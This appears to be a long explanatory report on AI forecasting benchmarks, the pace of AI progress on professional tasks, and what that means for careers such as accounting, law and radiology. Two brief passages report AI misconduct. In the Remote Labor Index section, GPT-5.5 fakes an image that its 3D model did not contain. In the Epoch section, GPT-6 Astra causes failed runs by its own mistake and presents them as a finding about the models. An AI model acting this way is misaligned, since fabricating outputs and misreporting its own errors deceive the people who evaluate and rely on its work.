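AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cups, which are open to everyone. Preseen's system came third in the spring of 2026, and on 20 August, partway through the summer Cup, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches. Entrants can also rank high partly by answering more questions than most. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of more than 1,100 entrants in the spring Cup, but only 54 entrants answered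 more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot came 33rd among them too.

### Good Judgment's objections

The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. Good Judgment's Hatch adds, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, that the newer systems and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

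The Metaculus results answer much of this objection. The Pros faced current bots on identical questions, and in the spring they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead over bots as evidence for its side, but in the spring results, published in September, that lead had almost disappeared. Hatch's remaining point is that the Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams and qualify differently. Nobody has yet published a contest between those teams and the best AI on the same questions.

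Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and found that it only matched the market. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters beat the market. For example, they put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100 percent, while the market put it in the low 90s. The gain on that decision was small, because a forecast of 90 percent would have had a Brier score of only 0.01.

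Superforecasters may depend on prices too. Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the market prices they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This matters to the accountant because there is probably no active market on the reliability of audit agents, so an AI forecaster would have no price to start from.

### Questions about AI

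Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus has published a separate score for questions about what AI can do. ForecastBench divides its results into market and dataset questions. Metaculus included AI among the topics of its spring tournament but broke down the results by the form of the question, such as yes-or-no or numeric, not by topic. Some of its AI questions were about company news, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Success on those questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting benchmark scores.

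A good overall score can't fill this gap. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* found that models' forecasting ability varied greatly with what the researchers asked and how they asked it. The few known results on AI progress are poor. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2026. OpenAI published its solution in September, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.90. This one miss could be bad luck, but most human errors about AI test scores have also been underestimates.

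AI forecasters may share the human habit of expecting too little change. Metaculus reminds the model in its standard instructions that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That is sensible advice for most news, since 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament ended in "no", but it is riskier for a benchmark score that doubles within months. Because its training data stops at some date, a model may also start from an outdated idea of what AI can do. According to Metaculus, searching for recent news reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

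Extending a simple trend predicted AI's progress in forecasting better than people did. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench and that extending the trend put parity in November 2026. AI reached parity about four months earlier than that. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Matching superforecasters is a slightly lower bar than beating them, but those dates still look late.

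The evidence also covers shorter periods than a learner needs. Metaculus's spring questions had answers by May, so they tested forecasts of about five months at most. Systems that matched superforecasters in July 2026 can't have a record on twelve-month forecasts until July 2027, and the accountant must decide before then.

### Conditional questions

A law student might ask, "If AI reaches this level, will firms still hire juniors to do legal research?" This is a conditional question, which asks how likely one event is if another happens. FutureSearch's system, described in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, answers such questions by forecasting the outcome twice, once with the condition true and once with it false. If the two forecasts are nearly the same, the system has found little connection between AI reaching that level and firms hiring juniors for legal research.

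Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters. They are preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.

Anyone can check whether an AI forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose it gives a 50 percent chance of a sharp fall in junior hiring if AI reaches the stated level, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. If the chance of reaching the level is 60 percent, the overall chance of a sharp fall must be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 percent. An overall forecast of 55 percent would be inconsistent whatever the chance of reaching the level, because the overall chance must lie between 20 and 50 percent.

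Language models often give probabilities that contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events in stock-market data, then calculated how much profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. This profit is zero if the probabilities are consistent. The models' answers often allowed a guaranteed profit, especially when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

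Even a consistent answer may not tell the student what AI does to hiring. AI may be more likely to reach the stated level if the economy is strong and investment stays high, and a strong economy also creates legal work. Hiring could then look healthy in the forecast even if AI reduces it. One remedy is to ask about more combinations, such as strong AI with a weak economy, and compare cases that differ only in AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

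### Turning a worry into a question

"AI will soon make my job pointless" is too vague to forecast, because people could disagree about whether it had come true. A resolvable question has a date, a threshold and a source that settles the answer. The table shows how the accountant and the law student might write their questions.

| Part of the question | Accountant | Law student |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Nobody will pay me to supervise audit agents | Firms will stop hiring juniors for research |
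| Condition | None | An AI system scores at least 90 percent on a named legal-research benchmark by 31 December 2027 |
| Threshold | The best public model passes every check in at least 95 percent of attempts | Advertisements for paralegals are at least 25 percent below their level in the same month of 2026 |
| Date | 31 January 2028 | November 2028 |
| Source | Results from the creators of FinancialAuditBench, on the original 45 workpapers | Monthly count from a named job site |
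| If the source publishes nothing | The question is void | The question is void |

The accountant's date is the end of the agent course's payback period. The threshold comes from the earlier assumption that the course loses its value once agents get fewer than one workpaper in twenty wrong. Naming the 45 original workpapers prevents a later, easier version of the test from settling the question. Without the last row, "no" could mean either that agents fell short or that nobody tested them.

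For the law student, a count of paralegal advertisements is only a substitute for a measure of how much research the new staff will do. Firms could hire as many paralegals as before and give them different work. There may be no better source. In Alexander's example about colds, FutureSearch's system produced a warning that the United States doesn't routinely count them, so a real fall by half might be hard to prove. Professional question writers also have difficulty, and Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament.

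Before relying on the answer, the accountant can ask the same question with thresholds of 90, 95 and 99 percent. The probability should fall or stay the same as the threshold rises. Andrews and Sarkar's results also suggest leaving out personal details, such as the price of the course, and rewording the question to see whether the answer changes. Five versions would cost about $40 at the price Alexander paid.

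## Does AI improve at all professional tasks together?

The accountant can follow scores on tests of audit and bookkeeping, but most workers have nothing comparable. According to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, only 208 of 923 American occupations, including 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations, have a task that appears in at least five benchmark questions. Workers without such tests have to forecast from the trend for AI in general or for another line of work, which is reliable only if AI improves at different tasks at about the same pace.

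An early experiment suggested that AI's abilities are uneven. In 2023, researchers at Harvard Business School and elsewhere gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 worked about a quarter faster and produced clearly better work. But when the assignment was to reconcile a spreadsheet with interview notes, 84 percent of the consultants without GPT-4 reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it. The researchers called the boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but later researchers have had to ask whether AI still advances this unevenly.

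The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech. It contrasts two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a rising tide, it gets somewhat better at everything at once. It concludes that progress on written work looks like a rising tide.

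### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

Mertens and colleagues started from O*NET, the US government's list of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. They then had GPT-5 write concrete examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. Finally, they collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

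People with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers. Each first confirmed that an example was realistic, then rated five models' answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. A 7 means that a manager would accept the answer as it stands, an 8 that it matches an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Sixty percent of the answers earned at least a 7, about 50 percent at least an 8, and 27 percent a 9.

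### A flat success curve

Like METR, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve that relates success to the time a person needs:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. For a 15-minute task, log₁₀(t) is 1.18, so the log-odds are 0.70 and the predicted success rate is 67 percent. For an eight-hour task, which is 32 times as long, log₁₀(t) is 2.68, the log-odds are 0.30 and the predicted rate is 57 percent, only ten percentage points lower.

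The curve is much steeper for METR's software tasks. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same formula to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08 for every tenfold increase in task length, four times as fast as in their own data. The last column of the table applies METR's slope to a curve that meets theirs at 2.75 hours, the median length in the MIT data.

| Time a person needs | Success on MIT's curve | Success with METR's slope |
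|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 82% |
| 2.75 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 48% |
| 80 hours | 51% | 24% |

On the steep curve, short tasks are fairly safe to hand over and long ones are not, so a worker can guess the risk from a task's length. Length helps little with that guess on the flat curve. In the MIT data, including task length improves the statistical fit by only about half a percent over a formula that ignores it.

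Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The fitted success rate of models from 2025 was 8 percentage points higher than that of models from 2023 and 2024 on 15-minute tasks, and 9 points higher on eight-hour tasks. Larger models outperformed smaller ones by 9 points on the short tasks and 7 on the long ones. An employer who pays for a larger model therefore gains slightly less on long assignments than on short ones, while waiting for a newer model helps about equally with both.

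### Two speeds from one curve

Mertens and colleagues report that AI's failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. They also report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Both figures describe the same improvement, though the first sounds slow and the second extremely fast.

Among the leading models, the odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If AI now succeeds at a task 60 percent of the time, its odds are 1.5 to one. At that pace, the odds would be about 2.26 to one a year later, which is a success rate of 69 percent. The failure rate would take about 2.4 years to fall from 40 percent to 20 percent.

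The doubling time is the log-odds of success lost when a task doubles in length, divided by the log-odds gained each month. For the leading models, a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by 0.308, so a doubling lowers them by 0.093. Progress adds 0.411 a year, or 0.034 a month, which offsets a doubling in 2.7 months. In the second quarter of 2024, the leading models succeeded at 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. After 2.7 months, they should have succeeded at 60 percent of three-hour tasks, but their success on the hour-and-a-half tasks would have risen only from 60 to 62 percent.

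With METR's slope, the same yearly gain would double the task length every nine and a half months. The 2.7-month figure is short largely because the curve is flat, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate. Someone who compared 2.7 months with METR's recent figure of four months could easily conclude that AI is taking over office work faster than programming, but the data don't show that.

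The flat curve also means that high reliability arrives slowly. According to the fitted curve, the leading models up to August 2025 had at least an 80 percent chance of success only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens and colleagues tested whether the difference in slope between the METR and MIT curves is an artefact. METR includes tasks that take a person only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones reduces its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in workers' time estimates would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Combining strong and weak models could hide steeper individual curves, but most single-model curves in the MIT data are about as flat as the combined one.

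Combining models seems to matter more in METR's data. GPT-5's 50% and 80% time horizons imply that its log-odds of success fall by about 1.9 when tasks are ten times longer. The contrast between software and other work may therefore be greater than four to one for individual models.

The researchers favor the explanation that the work itself differs. A long programming task often consists of steps that depend on one another, so one undetected mistake ruins the result, and a longer task has more steps that can go wrong. In their model, the slope measures how much faster these dependent steps accumulate as tasks get longer. In much office writing, a mistake does less damage. A manager can still use a staff memo if one paragraph is weak.

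The design of the study probably contributes as well. A person who needs eight hours for a task that can be described in 150 words and answered in 700 may spend much of that time finding documents, checking figures and asking colleagues. The AI received the necessary information in the prompt. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge leaving out work with files and repeated exchanges with other people, which may be the parts that make long assignments hard for AI. The word limit mattered less, since 84 percent of the answers were under 600 words.

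Ratings can also be wrong. When workers accept some bad answers and reject some good ones, the measured success rate moves toward the middle at every task length, which flattens the curve and makes progress look slower. Mertens and colleagues think these errors probably didn't bias their estimates much. They excluded workers who failed more than one of four attention checks, and the slope was nearly the same for workers who failed none as for those who failed one.

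### From legal work to repair

Success rates differ between fields, though less than one might expect from the 2023 experiment with consultants. The table shows the slope for some of the 22 job families in the study.

| Field | Success rate | Average human time | Fall in log-odds for a tenfold longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | None detected |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | 0.18 |
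| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 0.28 |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | 0.15 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | None detected |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | None detected |

The study left out purely physical tasks, so the 69 percent for repair work covers written work such as fault reports and maintenance plans, not fixing a boiler. The legal figure is based on only 600 ratings of about 120 examples and could be off by several percentage points.

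If the odds of success in every field grow by half each year, legal work is about a year behind the average of 60 percent and two years behind repair. Business and financial work, which includes accounting, is about five months behind the average. Assuming equal growth is roughly right for this period, because newer models improved by similar amounts in most fields.

These lags are short compared with the time it takes to change profession. Someone who left office administration for law because AI does worse at legal tasks would gain about 17 months by this measure, but qualifying as a lawyer takes much longer. Mertens and colleagues warn that workers may struggle to escape automation by moving to written tasks that AI currently does less well. Their warning covers only tasks where a language model could help, and many jobs also include physical or personal work that the study did not test.

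### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues extend the trend to project that by 2030, AI will produce acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time. The range is 85 to 96 percent for answers as good as an average worker's and 78 to 91 percent for better answers. These ranges reflect differences between short and long tasks, so they are not confidence intervals.

The researchers describe the projection as an upper bound, since it assumes progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025. They expect a slowdown because companies may not be able to keep multiplying the computing power they use, and improvements in chips and algorithms may become harder to find.

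So far, the pace of improvement has increased. The newest models in the study came out in August 2025, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled two months later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

If the pace of progress on everyday written work had also doubled in October 2025 and stayed there, AI would reach the level projected for the start of 2030 around November 2027. METR's interval for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, would put that date anywhere between March 2027 and January 2029. The calculation may not hold, because METR's estimate concerns one company and well-specified tasks, and nobody has yet published workers' ratings of the 2026 models on the MIT tasks. Even so, the 88 to 97 percent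 is what the pace of 2024 and 2025 would produce, and AI could exceed it well before 2030, so "upper bound" is no longer a good description.

### Whole projects and professional deliverables

Two other tests use tasks closer to the work that clients and employers pay for. The first, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and experts compared AI's finished product with a professional's. AI's performance improved roughly in a straight line over time.

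The best model at GDPval's launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47 percent against the professionals, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. The best score later reached about 74 percent, counting ties as successes. More recent results are Elo ratings, which rank models by how often one beats another. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of nine points means winning about 51 percent of the time, so the three are practically equal. A learner can't tell from such a ranking how often any of them does a professional's job acceptably.

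The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test, the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects include animation, architecture, audio, product design and data analysis, but none require talking to the client. Three reviewers vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version of each project as at least as good as the freelancer's.

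In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Of the failures that Scale AI analysed, 46 percent were of amateur quality and 36 percent were incomplete, and some were both. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

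The odds of success on these projects therefore grew about 27-fold in little more than a year, while on the MIT tasks they had been growing by half. A freelance designer who saw the 2.5 percent figure and began a year-long course would have finished it in a very different market. Part of the rise up to July came from better testing conditions. The testers raised the budget per project from $30 to between $50 and $150, gave the agents stronger software and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. The same gain in ability can also change the odds more on a strict test than on a lenient one, just as each benchmark in Ho and colleagues' index has its own slope.

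Even with those allowances, the result weakens one of the MIT conclusions. Mertens and colleagues think AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers on a narrow set of tasks within a single year. AI has not outperformed workers on the freelance projects, but its success rate rose from almost zero to two in five. A flat curve shows that long and short tasks improve together, but both may still improve quickly.

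The freelance projects do support the finding about length. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer, so it did not calculate time horizons for them. AI still couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but it took only minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would take a person hours. The centre connects this to the jagged frontier in the 2023 experiment. Averages over a whole field, like those in the MIT study, can hide such differences between neighbouring tasks.

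Scoring such work by machine is still unreliable. The centre built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D software.

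The gap between GDPval's 47 percent and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5 percent in autumn 2025 arose partly because, as Windfall Trust points out, GDPval describes each task in detail, whereas freelancers' clients often leave much unsaid. Even the freelance projects are more clearly defined than a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which reviewed both tests for Epoch AI, concludes that progress on them should correlate with real usefulness, but that high scores would not mean AI could do a whole digital profession from start to finish.

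### Borrowing a trend for one profession

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks its own employees do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that staff have to meet. The work on every task would still have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

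The models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. They were already good enough at making basic charts that Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Within one small organisation, AI had largely taken over one task but not others done in the same week, and the staff could not have worked out which from an average for research organisations.

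The MIT formula predicts that in January 2028, when the accountant's agent course should have repaid its cost, the best models will give acceptable answers to 84 percent of eight-hour tasks. The figure for business and finance is about 82 percent, because the field lags by five months. This may be a fair estimate for drafting a letter to a client from facts already gathered, but it is a poor one for tax work that starts from a client's records.

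Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests that harder kind of work with 50 professional tax assignments, averaging 36 files each. Agents must search the records for issues the client may have missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, satisfied at least 95 percent of the scoring criteria in only 10.8 percent of its attempts. The MIT formula would give today's best models a success rate of about 77 percent on an average eight-hour task, but it counts a short answer as a success if one worker finds it usable, while *DAYJOB* requires nearly everything to be right.

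Newer models have improved at nearly every kind of written work that researchers have tested, which is good evidence that AI will improve at a given profession's tasks. This general trend doesn't show how well AI does those tasks now, so forecasters need to test it on them. They can safely estimate the pace of improvement only from work that resembles those tasks in what the AI receives, what it must produce and how strictly someone checks the result.

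Whether the accountant's tax qualification looks worthwhile can depend on which rate of improvement the forecast uses. If AI improves at those tax assignments as fast as it has on the Remote Labor Index, its success rate would rise from 10.8 to 50 percent in about eight months, by August 2027, long before the accountant finishes the exams. At the rate in the MIT study, the same rise would take about five years, until early 2032, after the qualification has repaid its cost. The accountant should give more weight to the earlier date, because the tax assignments are more like the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which also involve many files and a strict standard. But those projects are mostly creative and technical, and AI's scores on them have been rising for only a year.

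## Do forecasts of AI ability show which skills will be valuable?

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years AI would do better than these doctors, who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, he added that it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already".

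Ten years later, the United States is short of radiologists. An American radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so a doctor who ignored Hinton and began one in 2016 would have finished around 2021 or 2022. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Predicting that AI would read scans without human help was within Hinton's expertise. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do, on medical law and on how many scans patients would need. In 2025, Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis.

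### Why radiologists kept their jobs

The prediction came partly true. By 2017, the AI model CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, a few of which may work without a doctor looking at the image.

These models did less well in hospitals than in tests. Most look for one condition in one kind of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. Similarly, older software for reading mammograms had improved radiologists' accuracy in trials, but a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using it carried out 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer.

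Meanwhile, the number of American radiologists rose 17 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger. An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed puts the increase at about 10 percent over the past decade. Radiologists' average pay rose about 48 percent between 2015 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days.

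Part of the explanation is that reading scans is a minority of radiologists' work. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36 percent of their time reading scans and the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had taken over all the reading, each radiologist could have handled about 1.56 times as many cases (1 divided by 0.64). Case loads grew by only 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, so there might not have been enough work for everyone. Some radiologists are also far more exposed to automation than the average suggests. Jeff Chang, who later co-founded an AI company, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift.

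Rules and insurance also kept people in the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm many patients.

Demand also grew when scans became quicker to read. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, as doctors began ordering scans they had once reserved for exceptional cases.

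Radiologists' jobs may not stay safe. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this, but describes health leaders who think the main obstacle is regulation. A change in the payment rules could therefore reduce the value of a radiologist's training even if AI did not improve. Gans finds the profession's survival reassuring for other workers, since radiology seemed clearly at risk. It is less reassuring for programmers, who need no licence and whose customers can use AI-written code without a professional's signature.

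### The advice to learn to code

At about the time that Hinton was warning people off radiology, 80,000 Hours recommended learning to code and learning data science. Demand for both skills then grew rapidly. By 2025, 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* listed coding among the skills with an uncertain future. Employment of American software developers had been flat in 2024 after years of growth, although data science employment had grown by 20 percent in 2023.

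A forecast of AI ability made in 2016 would have led learners to the wrong conclusion about both fields. AI was becoming good at reading images, and Andrew Ng's table of AI's abilities that year did not include programming. Yet the advice to code was good for those who followed it early. Someone who spent a year learning in 2016 had several years of strong demand to make up for that year, even if the skill is worth less now.

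80,000 Hours thinks that spending one or two months learning to code may now be worth more than before, because a beginner with AI can build far more, while several years of study may be worth less. AI has become much better at programming since 80,000 Hours published this view, which gives more reason to doubt the value of the longer training. Even a short course is only worthwhile if the learner gets better results than they would by asking an agent to write the program.

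### When AI takes part of a job

The same advance in AI can create jobs or destroy them. Suppose a firm's analysts write 100 reports a week and each report takes 10 hours. The firm needs 25 analysts working 40 hours a week to do those 1,000 hours of work. If AI takes over 6 of the 10 hours, each analyst can write 10 reports a week instead of 4, or 2.5 times as many.

| Reports that clients want each week | Hours of human work | Analysts needed |
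|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change in demand) | 400 | 10 |
| 160 | 640 | 16 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 40 |

Employment grows only if demand rises to more than 2.5 times its earlier level. If AI costs almost nothing and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price of a report falls by 60 percent, so 250 reports cost clients as much as 100 did before. Employment therefore grows only if clients spend more on reports in total. Economists call demand elastic when a lower price increases total spending.

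The result also depends on how long people spend checking AI's work. If checking adds 2 hours, a report takes 6 hours of human time, output per worker rises to only 1.67 times its earlier level, and demand for 167 reports a week is enough to keep all 25 analysts employed. Unreliable AI can therefore protect jobs for a time.

Bank teller employment rose after one kind of automation and fell after another. When cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers in a typical American branch fell from 21 to 13, according to 80,000 Hours. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened enough new ones that total teller employment rose until 2008. Tellers also spent more time talking to customers, which became the more valuable part of the job. Online banking then removed much of the reason to visit a branch, and employment fell.

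In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". Each worker's output would then rise tenfold, so demand would have to rise tenfold to keep everyone employed. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes another way for the jobs to survive. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents might spend more hours on each client's strategy, the remaining tenth of the old job, and clients might pay for the better service.

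### Jobs as linked tasks

That possibility depends on how the tasks in a job affect one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. In such jobs, one badly done task can ruin the whole result, just as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose tax advice consists of collecting a client's figures, calculating the tax and recommending a plan. An adviser who is short of time does the first two tasks at a quality of 0.9 and the third at 0.6, so the quality of the whole job is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.49. If AI takes over the first two tasks at the same quality, and the adviser uses the extra time to raise the recommendation to 0.9, the quality of the whole job rises by 50 percent, to 0.73. The adviser's judgement is then worth more than before.

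If the AI did the calculation at only 0.5, the total would be 0.41 even with the better recommendation, and the firm would do better without the AI. AI can thus improve for years without making a difference to a firm, until one more small improvement makes automation worthwhile. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the gain from automating the next, so firms may adopt several tools at once. A steady rise in test scores is therefore not a reason to expect employment to change at the same steady pace.

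Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. They treat work as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can do in a row without a person in between. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because the step falls between two that AI already does. Someone who learns to do one step better than AI could find that no firm wants to interrupt the process for them to do it.

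Firms can also redesign jobs. When AI reads scans, a hospital might have one person both advise other doctors and monitor the AI, or hire a specialist for each task. In an analysis of office jobs exposed to AI by the economists Freund and Mann, workers who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while those who specialise in dealing with customers and coordinating work stay and earn more. Two people with the same job title can therefore need different forecasts.

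### Which tasks take expertise

Pay also depends on how many people can do the work that remains. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers changed in similar ways between 1980 and 2018. Both lost many routine tasks, but pay and employment moved in opposite directions. The wages in the table are adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
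| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their average hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks: jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their average hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Computers took over the simpler part of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that needed training to solve. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Computers also took over stock clerks' routine tasks, such as working out prices, but those had been the expert part of the job. The remaining work was mostly counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone could do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

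Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Their model assumes that demand is elastic, and they acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks might instead have fallen because businesses needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* describes two more examples from a talk by Autor. The growth in taxi driving fits the pattern because technology made the job easier to enter. Proofreaders became fewer and better paid after software took over spell-checking.

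The accountant's tax qualification could gain or lose value. If AI first takes over simple returns, the remaining work becomes harder, and people who have passed the exams should earn more, though there may be fewer of them. If AI becomes reliable at working out how the law applies to a family business, and people mainly explain the answer to the family, someone without the exams could do much of the job. The qualification would then lose value even if the number of tax advisers grew. A forecast of AI ability would help the accountant only if it covered separate tasks within tax work. Autor and Thompson (2026) apply their framework to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement* and conclude that it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive.

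### Four tests of a skill's value

80,000 Hours turns much of this economics into four tests of whether AI will make a skill more valuable. It recommends skills that meet at least two, and ideally all four. The examples are from 80,000 Hours.

| Test | A skill or service that does well | One that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for AI | Setting an organisation's strategy | Routine writing |
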